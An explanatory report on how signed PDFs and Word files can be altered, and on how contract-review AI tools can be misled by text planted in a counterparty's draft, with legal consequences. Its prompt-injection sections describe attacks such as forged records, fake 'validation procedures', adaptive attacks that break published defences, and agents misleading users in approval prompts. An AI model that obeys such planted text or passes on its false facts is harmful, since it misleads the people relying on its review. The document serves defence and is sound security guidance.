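The date in an ordinary signature may come from the signer's computer, whose clock the signer can change. A trusted timestamp comes from an independent service, which receives the file's hash, adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the contract, but its signature is evidence that the file existed by that time. After the signer's certificate expires, a timestamp can still show that the signature was made before the expiry date.

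Online signing services also keep audit records, which typically list who received the document, when each person opened and signed it, and how the service checked their identity. In *Usability of Token-based and Remote Electronic Signatures* (2025), participants signed a PDF through DocuSign and confirmed their identity with a one-time password sent to their phone.

An audit record should include the hash of the final file. Without it, the record may show that the customer signed something but not whether the cap was twelve months or two. The record is also limited to the information available to the service. If the service identifies people only by their email address, an intruder in the lawyer's mailbox can sign, and the record will list the lawyer as the signer. Requiring a code sent to the lawyer's phone makes this harder.

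### Shadow attacks on signed PDFs

Someone can change a PDF after it is signed without altering the signed bytes. PDF programs can save edits by adding them to the end of the file, which is called an incremental update. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (2025) explains that programs add signatures this way too. If the customer signs after the supplier, the customer's signature comes after the bytes the supplier signed, and the supplier's signature has to remain valid. PDF viewers therefore have to distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones.

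In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that attackers could exploit these decisions, and vendors tightened their checks. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) then showed that attackers could get past the new checks by preparing the file before anyone signed it. The signer sees harmless content, and the attacker makes different content appear afterwards. A counterparty that drafts the contract is well placed to do this because it prepares the file.

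The researchers tested 29 PDF viewers, counting the Windows, macOS and Linux versions of a program separately. In 16 of them, at least one kind of attack changed the content while the signature still appeared valid.

| Class | What changes after signing | Viewers fully vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | A picture or form field disappears and reveals what was under it | 12 |
| Replace | A form field shows another value, or a new font changes how characters look | 16 |
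| Hide-and-replace | A second version of the content, inactive at signing, takes the place of the first | 16 |

In one demonstration, the signer saw a charity's bank details on a transfer form, and the later reader saw the attacker's.

Another ten viewers had limited vulnerability because they showed the same warning for an attack as for a legitimate second signature. People who see that warning on every contract with two signatures will probably learn to ignore it. The remaining three viewers resisted every attack, but only because they marked a signature invalid after any addition, including a legitimate countersignature.

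When the researchers tested again in December 2020, seven months after reporting the flaws, vendors had fixed 15 of the 26 affected viewers. Adobe said it now compares the document with and without the later additions. LibreOffice began marking a signature as invalid if an addition changes the content.

The font attack works like the deceptive fonts that can disguise a term in a draft. The page shows the attacker's digits while an AI reads the original ones from the extracted text. Comparing that text with OCR output of the page would reveal the change.

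Before signing, the researchers' detection tool can search for some shadow content, but not for the replace class, because an extra font or form field looks normal then. After signing, it can remove the additions and compare the result with the current document. The researchers tuned and tested the tool on the same 26 files, so its error rate on real contracts is unknown.

A company can also detect these attacks by hashing the whole file after the last party signs. Anything added later changes the hash, even if the viewer still shows valid signatures. This does not help a bank or court that receives only the altered copy and has no earlier hash to compare it with.

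### Attacks on certified PDFs

The first signature on a certified PDF specifies which later changes are allowed. The strictest of three levels allows none, the middle level allows people to fill in forms and add signatures, and the loosest also allows comments and other annotations. A company might certify a standard contract so that the other side can sign it but not rewrite it.

Rohlmann and colleagues used the permitted changes to cover the certified text. Both an annotation and a new signature field can look like ordinary contract text, and the signature field can contain any words or picture. The attacker has to sign that field, but can do so with a certificate they made themselves. In one example, the researchers covered a share price with $100,000,000.

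They tested 26 PDF programs, again counting versions for different operating systems separately. When limited to features that the PDF standard allows, the annotation attack worked without any warning in the main status bar in 15 programs, and the signature attack in eight. Including programs that gave only a general notice, 24 of the 26 were affected. The other two, both macOS versions, could not confirm certified files with added signatures, which limited their use for contracts.

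In these standard-compliant tests, every program that had a panel separate from the main status bar listed the added annotations there. The researchers then exploited bugs in 15 programs to hide the annotations from that panel. Eleven programs also failed to enforce the permission levels correctly.

Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released patches in late 2020 and early 2021. The PDF standard itself allowed this flexibility, so the researchers also proposed changes to the standard. Until software enforces stricter rules, a company can forbid annotations and place all signature fields before it certifies a contract.

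The PDF Association, an industry group, notes that the archive format PDF/A-2 and its successors require a signature to cover the whole document except the signature itself. This prevents unsigned gaps in the signed version, but it cannot protect bytes added later.

### Signatures in Microsoft Office

A modern Word document is a compressed package of files that hold its text, styles, fonts and other data. *Every Signature is Broken* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2023) found that an Office signature covers only part of this package, and that Office can display content from the unsigned part as if it were signed.

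Researchers developed five classes of attack on signed Microsoft Office documents. Some added text or changed how the signed text looked. Others exploited Office's repair feature or its support for older documents. The most powerful let an attacker take a signature from an unrelated source, such as a login message, and make Word accept it on a document written from scratch.

The researchers tested five versions of Office for Windows, three for macOS and three builds of OnlyOffice, a competing program. Every version was vulnerable to at least one attack, and the Windows versions of Office were vulnerable to all five classes of attack. The macOS versions of Office did not check signatures. They displayed a message that a document contained signatures even when the researchers had emptied the signature file.

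Microsoft acknowledged the flaws in 2022 but decided they did not need immediate attention. By June 2023, it had fixed four of the five classes of flaws in the retail version of Office 2021, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office application* (2023). The attack that reused a signature from elsewhere still worked, and the long-term support version of Office 2021 had no fixes. Nobody appears to have published a later test, so companies should not rely on a signed Word file as the final record. A signed PDF, checked in an updated viewer, is safer.

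The researchers also found that Word can load a picture from a web address each time someone opens the document. The signature covers the address, but whoever controls the website can replace the picture. If a supplier put its price list in such a picture, the prices could change without any change to the signed file, so neither the signature nor a hash would detect it.

### Flaws found since

Researchers continue to find errors in how PDF programs check signatures. In April 2025, LibreOffice disclosed that its software could accept some invalid signatures as valid (*PDF signature forgery with adbe.pkcs7.sha1 SubFilter*, 2025). In December, Adobe (2025) fixed two signature verification flaws in Acrobat and Reader. It rated both moderate and knew of no attacks using them, but did not explain what an attacker could change.

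Two flaws in Foxit's PDF programs, also published in December 2025, are more relevant to contracts. NVD's *CVE-2025-59803 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes scripts that run during signing and change other pages after the signer has reviewed them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59802* (2025) describes scripts that could show or hide layers of a signed document because the signature did not cover which layers were visible. Foxit has fixed both flaws.

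A hash recorded after signing may not reveal either attack. The altered page in the first attack could already be in the file when the company computes the hash, and the script in the second can change what the viewer displays without changing the stored file. It is safest to turn off scripts in PDF viewers used for signing and to reread the signed copy in a different program.

### What the EU's eIDAS rules require

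The EU's eIDAS regulation distinguishes simple, advanced and qualified electronic signatures. A typed name can be a simple signature, and the definition does not require such a signature to reveal later changes to the document.

Under Article 26, an advanced signature must identify the signer and be uniquely linked to that person. The signer must be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep control of the means of signing, such as a private key. The signature must also be linked to the signed data so that "any subsequent change in the data is detectable".

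A qualified signature must meet the same conditions, and the signer must also use a certified signing device and have a certificate from a provider with official qualified status. *QoeSiGN* (Koch, Krenn and Hofer, 2025) describes this as the highest level of technical protection under eIDAS. It also warns that the provider is a single point of failure if it computes the signature alone, and proposes dividing that task among several parties.

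A change can be detectable even if the viewer does not show it. In a shadow attack, an expert could find the additions at the end of the PDF while an ordinary user sees only a valid signature. For qualified signatures, Article 32 also requires the validation system to give the correct result and let the recipient detect security problems, which a viewer with one of the Bochum flaws would fail to do. For a valuable contract, the customer should therefore use a dedicated validation service as well as a PDF viewer.

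### Bytes, not meaning

A correct signature check shows only that the signed bytes have not changed. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (Popescu, 2012) demonstrated a file that opened as a PDF or, when its extension was changed, as an image with different content. The signature stayed valid because every bit was the same. The demonstration is old and may not work in current software, but it shows that the same signed bytes can be displayed as different content.

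White text in the supplier's draft becomes part of the signed file if nobody removes it before signing. The signature remains valid, and the customer's AI tool may read the hidden text each time someone asks about the agreement. Removing the text from the signed file would invalidate the signature. The customer can instead keep the original as evidence and give the AI a separate, cleaned copy, with a record of the original's hash.

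A signature also preserves any term that someone altered earlier, so the comparison with the last approved draft has to happen before signing.

The signature does not cover the AI's output or the entries in the contract database. A "signed" label beside an entry could therefore lead an employee to trust a value that nobody signed.

A tool may also extract text without checking the signature. A buyer can test this by changing one digit in a copy of a signed PDF and uploading it. The tool should warn that the signature is invalid before it answers questions about the contract.

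### Tying an extracted term to the signed file

To make an extracted term checkable, the tool should store it with enough information to find its source:

| Field | Entry for the liability cap |
|---|---|
| Value | 12 months' fees |
| Exact passage | "The supplier's total liability in any year shall not exceed 12 months' fees" |
| Place | Page 14, clause 9 |
| Source file | SHA-256 hash of the final signed PDF |
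| Checked by | The lawyer's name and the date |

Before anyone relies on the value, ordinary software can verify the file's signatures, recompute its hash and look for the passage on page 14. It then compares the value with the passage. Each check catches a different kind of tampering:

| What an intruder changes | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The value in the database | The value does not match the passage |
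| The value and the stored passage | The passage is not on page 14 |
| The signed file, through an addition that the viewer accepts | The hash does not match |
| The signed text, the database entry and the stored hash | The signature is invalid |

The software should look for the passage in OCR text from the page image. If it searches only the extracted text, a hidden sentence saying that liability is unlimited could pass as a genuine source.

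A matching passage does not guarantee a complete answer. Clause 9 may contain the cap, but a sentence in clause 6 may override it, or a later amendment may have changed it. The record should therefore include the hashes of any amendments, and the software should mark the term as unchecked when a new amendment arrives. A lawyer still has to decide whether the AI found all the relevant clauses.

The company can also sign the record itself. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) proposes a two-party system in which the first party signs a hash that covers every document term. Its security proof shows that changing a term while keeping a valid signature would require breaking the underlying cryptography. Applied to a contract database, this would stop an intruder who could not use the signing key from changing "12" to "2" undetected. The lawyer should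 check the cap before the company signs the record, because the signature would also protect a value the AI got wrong.

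## Building contract tools that limit what planted text can do

Even if a company signs its contract records, the values in them still come from a model that reads the other side's text. As David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises, the tool should therefore use ordinary software to limit the damage when planted text misleads the model. He adds that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

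He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While an LLM processes a party's text, it should have only that party's privileges. In the example agreement, the supplier may propose terms but may not read the customer's playbook, email the finance department or change a bank account, so a model with the supplier's draft in its context should not be able to do those things either.

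### Training models to give documents less authority

AI developers have also tried to make models harder to mislead. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from documents and tools. They then used examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with higher-ranked instructions to train a model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting text.

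Recent models resist plain instructions planted in text well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that attacks on the model while it operated a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no added defence, followed only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions.

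These rates depend heavily on what the model is doing and how often the attacker can try. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A supplier that can buy the same tool can make 200 attempts in private. A tool could also block every attack in 129 scenarios and still have a true failure rate of about 2%. None of these tests used contracts.

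Training also protects much less against false information than against planted instructions. Choi and colleagues wrote emails in which part of the body imitated the formatting that separates one email from the next. The model mistook that part for a second email from a trusted colleague, and did the user's task using the attacker's facts. Across several kinds of office task, 49.1% of 108 such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2, which had resisted nearly every planted instruction. In a contract tool, a passage in the supplier's draft could imitate a separate record in which the customer's legal director approves a low cap.

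### Marking untrusted text, and attackers who adapt

A developer can use spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model to treat it only as data. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document so the model does not lose track of it. Both methods require very few resources and appear effective against a fixed list of attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what happens when the attacker adapts. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main automated attack wrote a piece of planted text, measured how well it worked, revised it and tried again. They broke all twelve published defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. Some of the twelve protect against users who want harmful answers. The others protect against prompt injection, including these:

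| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark the outside text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Screen text with a guard | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a guard | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

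With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against the marking methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. A supplier could write something similar, such as a "validation procedure" that any reviewer must follow before reporting on liability.

More than 500 people took part in an online attack competition. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

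The results show that attackers can break these defences, but not that a typical supplier would. Nasr and colleagues' attack software had access to the guards' confidence scores, which a supplier normally cannot see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker that learned only whether an attack had worked and had six rounds to improve it. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. The choice of model mattered more than the guard, since the same attacker succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

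Marking works better when the attacker cannot predict the marks. Choi and colleagues added a random code to the name of each data field, so that a forged record would lack the right code. This cut the success rate of their forged-data attacks from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list that the model processed as a whole. A contract tool could use such codes to separate the supplier's draft from the customer's own records with little loss in performance.

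### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

A contract tool can also keep the supplier's text away from the model that plans its actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes Willison's "dual LLM" design, in which one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text directly, while a second model with no tools reads that text and returns values.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL's planning model writes its plan as a short computer program, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), and the software also tracks where each value came from. Suppose the customer's lawyer asks CaMeL to find the liability cap in the supplier's draft and email it to Anna in finance.

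1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a program that opens the draft, has the reading model find the cap, looks up Anna's address and sends the email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The reading model reads the draft and returns the cap.
3. The software stores the cap with a label recording that it came from the supplier's draft.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. Anna's address came from the customer's own directory, so the email goes out.

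Planted text cannot add a step that sends the supplier another company's contract, because CaMeL wrote the program before anyone opened the draft. But if the lawyer had asked CaMeL to email "the contact named in the draft", the supplier would have controlled the address. A rule could use the labels to require the lawyer's approval before the tool sent anything confidential to that address.

Neither protection shows whether the liability cap is correct. The real liability clause and a false note on page 31 both come from the supplier's draft, so they carry the same label.

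### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, such as paying a bill, in which an attacker has tampered with some of what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on three of its task groups:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
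|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

The agents attempted these tasks with no attack under way, so the last two columns show what a customer would lose in normal use. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented about one attack in 77, but the agent completed three fewer tasks in every ten. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent could do little useful work.

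*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls CaMeL's drawbacks "comparatively modest" and predicts they will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. The drawbacks in the results above do not look modest, but all five models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may write better plans. Ma and several of his co-authors developed a competing defence, ROPE, so they had some incentive to find weaknesses in CaMeL.

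CaMeL also protects less well against forged data than against planted instructions. In tests by Choi and colleagues, separating the two models without tracking labels let 25.0% of forged-data attacks through, because the reading model returned the attacker's values. Adding CaMeL's normal label tracking reduced this only to 23.1%. The researchers found a bug that dropped some labels, so a coding mistake can make even a sound design fail.

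A strict version of CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Strict tracking also follows values that only determine whether a step runs. If the program alerts the lawyer when the cap is below twelve months, the alert depends on the supplier's draft even if its message does not mention the cap. Contract review consists largely of such conditions, so strict tracking would probably interrupt it often.

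A simpler option is to have ordinary software enforce a list of rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. When Ma and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with GPT-5.4-mini, 1.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.7% of tasks. In the same test, CaMeL was about as secure but completed far fewer tasks. Progent was weaker against forged data, and Choi and colleagues got 22.2% of their attacks past it.

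How the lawyer words a request also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside text. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded 32.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 60.5% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 79.2% when the outside text determined what to do. The last figure comes from only 24 attacks, but other models showed a similar pattern. "Change the payment deadline in clause 6 to 45 days" is therefore a safer request than "make the changes the supplier asks for in its cover note". The second request also rules out a fixed plan, because nobody can write the plan without reading the note.

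### A review tool for the example agreement

CaMeL has these drawbacks partly because a model has to write a new program for every request. A contract tool repeats the same review, so its developer can write the plan once, by hand. For the example agreement, the tool could work in four steps.

**The reading model fills in a form.** It receives only the supplier's draft and has no tools. The form has a field for each term the customer cares about, and each field accepts only one kind of answer. The liability cap must be a number of months' fees or "none found", and the uptime commitment must be a percentage. For each answer, the model also copies the exact passage and gives the clause number. The form has no field for approval, so the model can't approve the contract even if planted text tells it to.

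Ordinary code checks each value the model reports against the passage it quotes, and each passage against the visible page, as it would for a signed record. If the model reports a cap of 24 months but quotes "12 months' fees", the code rejects the answer.

Tests of a related control support using code here. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model protected in nine ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked the model's answers let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. That code looked for secrets rather than quotations, but searching for an exact passage is similarly mechanical.

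**A second model compares the form with the playbook.** Code can check the numbers, since seeing that two months is less than twelve takes no judgement. The model checks rules that depend on wording, such as whether an exclusion is "reasonable". It has to see the quoted passage to do this, and the passage could contain planted text, so this model has no tools either. It can return only "accept", "reject" or "ask a lawyer" for each field. Misleading text could still produce a wrong "accept", but it could not change the playbook or send anything out.

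**A person approves changes to important terms.** The tool saves no change to money, liability, contract length or bank details until a lawyer approves it. Code builds the approval screen, which shows the old value, the new value, the playbook rule and the passage from the contract.

The supplier could try several kinds of planted text against this tool:

| What the planted text tries to do | What happens |
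|---|---|
| Make the tool send out the customer's other contracts | It fails, because the reading model has no tools and sees no other contracts |
| Make the tool lower the minimum cap in the playbook | It fails, because neither model can edit the playbook |
| Make the model report a cap that appears nowhere in the contract | The code finds no matching passage and rejects the answer |
| Supply a false cap in white text | The code finds no matching passage on the visible page |
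| Make the model leave out the exclusion in clause 17 | It may succeed, because an omission has no passage to check |
| State a false fact in ordinary black type | It may succeed, because the passage exists |

Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination on contracts. The protections in the first two rows depend on permissions that software enforces, so they should hold however persuasive the planted text is. The last two depend on how well the model reading the contract resists that text, and on the lawyer.

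The tool can read the contract one clause at a time, in a fresh session for each, which makes it harder for planted text to cause omissions. Text planted on page 31 then cannot affect how the model reads clause 17. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate model call handles each document. But contract clauses refer to one another. A model that reads clause 9 alone will miss that clause 6 overrides it, so the tool must also read the whole contract. If the two readings differ, a lawyer should review the difference.

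The tool should log every answer that fails a check. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts can reveal an attack early. Three drafts in a row with passages that the code cannot find would be a good reason to look closely at the supplier's files. The log will not help if the supplier refined its text on its own copy of the tool.

### False statements with accurate quotations

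Suppose clause 9 of the supplier's draft caps liability at two months' fees, or $200,000. On page 31, a bracketed note in ordinary type reads, "Liability cap confirmed by both parties' lawyers at 12 months' fees." The reading model enters 12 in the form and quotes the note. The code confirms that the note is on page 31 and contains the number 12. The playbook requires at least twelve months, so the second model returns "accept". Every step has worked as designed, but the customer is about to sign the contract believing the cap is $1.2 million.

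However, the supplier needs clause 9 to limit its liability, so the clause has to stay in the contract, where the tool can find it. The form can require every passage that mentions a limit on liability, not just the cap, and code can separately search for words such as "liability", "exceed" and "months' fees". The search finds both figures, 2 and 12, and the tool sends the conflict to a lawyer. The developer can also make the form accept values only from numbered clauses. This would exclude a bracketed note, but a supplier could then put the false statement in a numbered clause.

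Checking the draft cannot verify a statement about something outside it. If, according to the note, the parties agreed the cap in a separate letter, the lawyer has to ask for that letter. The tool can at least detect that a passage refers to another document and mark the field as incomplete until somebody supplies the document.

### How well people spot planted text

The last step relies on a person, and the available evidence suggests that people are bad at spotting planted instructions. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people at a European university to review the instruction files that come with software, as reported in *You Told Me to Do It*. Each person read three files, each containing a planted instruction that could make an AI agent leak private data. None of the 15 identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 53% of the 45 reviews, they noticed nothing odd. In another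 40% they criticised only the grammar or phrasing, and in the rest they had a vague sense that something was wrong.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much a lawyer would miss. Kao and colleagues asked participants to make the files clearer without mentioning security, and the planted text looked like a normal installation step. A lawyer, by contrast, looks for terms that could hurt the client. With only 15 participants, the true share of people who would notice could be as high as about 18%. Still, the task resembles a common kind of contract review, in which a lawyer reads for legal risk without considering how a sentence might affect software. A company should tell its reviewers to look for text addressed to an AI and for notes that claim something is already settled.

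People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If one contract in a thousand contains planted text, a reviewer may never have seen any and has little reason to expect it in the next contract.

Frequent false alarms make this worse. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied computer reminders at American clinics in 2017. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. The same could easily happen to a contract lawyer whose guard raises dozens of false alarms for every real one. The lawyer may also start dismissing alarms from more reliable checks, such as a warning that the code could not find a passage.

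Limiting approvals to a few important terms keeps the added work small. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 contracts a year, each with two changes that need approval, and each approval takes three minutes. The approvals would take 1,000 hours a year. In-house teams reported to LegalOn that they spend an average of 3.1 hours reviewing a contract, which is 31,000 hours for 10,000 contracts, so the approvals would add about 3%. If the tool asked for approval of every edit, the lawyer would soon click through without reading.

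What the approval screen shows matters as much as how often it appears. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents that asked the user before running any command. A forged comment led the agents to tell the user that a project's maintainer had recommended the command. The researchers expect most users to approve such a request, but they did not test this. A contract tool's screen should therefore leave out the model's explanation, because a line like "The parties have confirmed the new cap" would reassure a lawyer. It should show the edit itself, with "12 months' fees" crossed out beside "2 months' fees", so that the lawyer can see the cap has dropped.

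A company can test its reviewers as well as its software. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check, to see who notices and to keep them alert. A legal department could occasionally add altered contracts to the review queue and count how many its lawyers catch. The lawyers would also see such contracts more often. The department has to remove the test contracts afterwards so that nobody signs one.

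### What OWASP, NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications. Its 2025 guidance recommends many of the measures above. It advises developers to define the format of the model's output and check it with code, give the model as few privileges as possible, and keep outside content separate and clearly marked. It also advises them to require human approval for high-risk actions and test the system as an attacker would. OWASP recommends filters too, but does not treat them as sufficient.

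NIST's 2025 report on attacks against AI similarly suggests that developers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed, because current defences do not give full protection. They could use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface. The reading model's form is one such interface. Both documents are voluntary, so a vendor can legally ignore them, and following them does not prove that a product is secure.

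Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. These must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err, a description that would fit planted text well. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks and does not prescribe a design.

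A tool that a company uses to review its own commercial contracts is normally not high-risk, because private contract review is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, and AI with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution. A tool like Brazil's Galileu could therefore fall under Article 15 if a court in the EU used it to help draft rulings, even if a contract review tool built on the same model would not.

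Some contract work may still qualify because of its purpose. The list covers AI that makes or informs decisions about employment terms, promotion or dismissal, and AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness. A tool that recommends whom to dismiss would be covered, but one that only extracts notice periods from employment contracts probably would not. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so a buyer should check which date applies.

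For most contract tools, the customer has to get these protections through its own agreement with the vendor. It can require that any model reading a counterparty's document has no access to other contracts and cannot send data out. It can also ask how often attackers succeed in tests on contracts when they can adapt over many attempts, and what share of ordinary tasks the tool completes with its protections on. If the vendor gives only the attack success rate, the customer can't tell whether the tool is secure only because it does very little.

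## Who bears the loss when a term was altered or misread

Suppose the supplier in the example agreement causes an outage that costs the customer $900,000. The customer can recover the whole amount if the liability cap is twelve months' fees, but only $200,000 if it is two months' fees. Who ultimately bears the remaining $700,000 depends mainly on when the wrong cap appeared and who put it there.

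| Situation | Cap in the signed file | Cap the customer believes in |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier secretly replaces "twelve" with "two" before signing | Two months | Twelve months |
| Someone edits the stored copy after signing | Twelve months | Two months, once it reads the altered copy |
| Clause 9 sets two months from the first draft, but planted text makes the customer's AI report twelve | Two months | Twelve months |

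Contract law differs between countries and, in the United States, between states. American courts often follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, but each state's courts decide whether to adopt them.

### A term changed before signing

In US states, a company that signs a contract generally has to honour it even if nobody at the company read it. Under this rule, called the duty to read, a party that overlooks a change normally bears the resulting loss, but there is an exception for fraud.

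In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied that exception under Michigan law. John Hand, a lawyer for the retailer Dayton-Hudson, lost his job in 1982. The company offered him $38,000 to sign a release giving up all claims against it. Hand believed his employment contract already entitled him to the money. He retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings and punctuation, but added wording that let him keep claims for age discrimination and breach of contract. A company official signed it without noticing the change, and Hand later sued the company on both grounds.

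The court held that Hand had committed fraud by not mentioning his changes. The company's failure to read the new release did not count against it, because Hand's trick had caused that failure. The court also upheld reformation, which means correcting the document to match what the parties agreed or, in this case, what the deceived party thought it was signing. Hand lost because the corrected release covered both of his claims.

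Reformation in Michigan usually requires a mistake shared by both parties. Hand argued that he had never agreed to give up his claims, so there was no agreement to restore. The court replied that a mistake on one side and fraud on the other are enough if clear and convincing evidence shows that the deceiver knew what the other party intended. One of the three judges doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to hold Hand to the company's version. He would have been more comfortable cancelling the release and making Hand return the $38,000, but he accepted the result because Hand had never offered to return it.

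A supplier that changes "twelve" to "two" in the final draft without telling the customer is in much the same position as Hand. The customer's case for reformation is stronger in one respect, because both sides had already agreed on twelve months. But it would be harder to prove, because Hand admitted in an affidavit that he had prepared the release "knowingly and deliberately", whereas a supplier can blame its software. The customer would need the earlier drafts and the emails that came with them. If the supplier sent a redline that showed the change, it didn't trick the customer, who probably has to accept the lower cap.

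The supplier could also plant text that makes the customer's own assistant change the cap. The altered draft would then come from the customer, unlike the release in Hand's case, but the supplier would still have caused the mistake and known about it. Section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts can let a mistaken party cancel a contract in such circumstances. Cancelling is less useful than reformation to a customer who wants to keep the service and recover $900,000.

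If an assistant altered the cap by accident and both companies thought they were signing a twelve-month cap, a court can correct the contract without finding fraud. But if the supplier noticed the "two" and honestly took it for a concession, only the customer was mistaken, and it will probably bear the $700,000 loss.

### A signed file changed afterwards

Editing a stored contract does not change what the parties agreed. If they signed a twelve-month cap, that cap still applies, whatever the copy in the customer's database shows. But the customer could lose money by relying on that copy. If it settles its $900,000 claim for $200,000, it has made a new agreement that may be hard to undo.

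When one party makes a fraudulent and material alteration to the contract itself, section 286 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts ends the other side's duties to that party. An alteration is material if it would change the parties' legal position if it took effect, as a lower cap would. Suppose the supplier secretly lowers the cap four months into the year. The customer could refuse to pay the remaining eight months' fees, which total $800,000. Under section 287, it could instead keep the original contract in force.

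This penalty does not apply if an outsider edited the file or the customer's AI tool damaged it by accident. The original contract remains in force, and the dispute is about which copy is genuine. A hash recorded at signing or a valid digital signature is valuable evidence in that dispute.

Money already sent to a thief is harder to recover. If an intruder changes the supplier's bank account in the customer's records and the customer pays the wrong account, the customer will normally still owe the supplier. The supplier may bear some of the loss if it was careless. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to send a buyer false payment instructions, and the buyer wired about $736,000 to the hacker. The Sixth Circuit, applying Ohio law, sent the case back for a trial on whether either company's carelessness had contributed to the loss.

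### An unchanged contract that the AI misreported

The customer's position is weakest when clause 9 contained the two-month cap all along. The supplier altered nothing, and anyone who read the clause would have seen the cap. The customer signed because its AI, misled by a false note on page 31, reported a twelve-month cap.

In his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec, Robert Nogacki argues that the supplier has deceived the customer just as if it had lied to the customer's interpreter, because its conduct gave the person who signed a false belief. He relies on section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers a lie told to one person in the expectation that it will reach another. A supplier that plants text expects the AI to pass it on to the customer's lawyer.

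Section 533 refers to a "third person", and software is not a person, but this may not matter much. A court could treat the AI as part of the customer's reading equipment, like software that reads a letter aloud to a blind person, and so treat the false statement as made directly to the customer.

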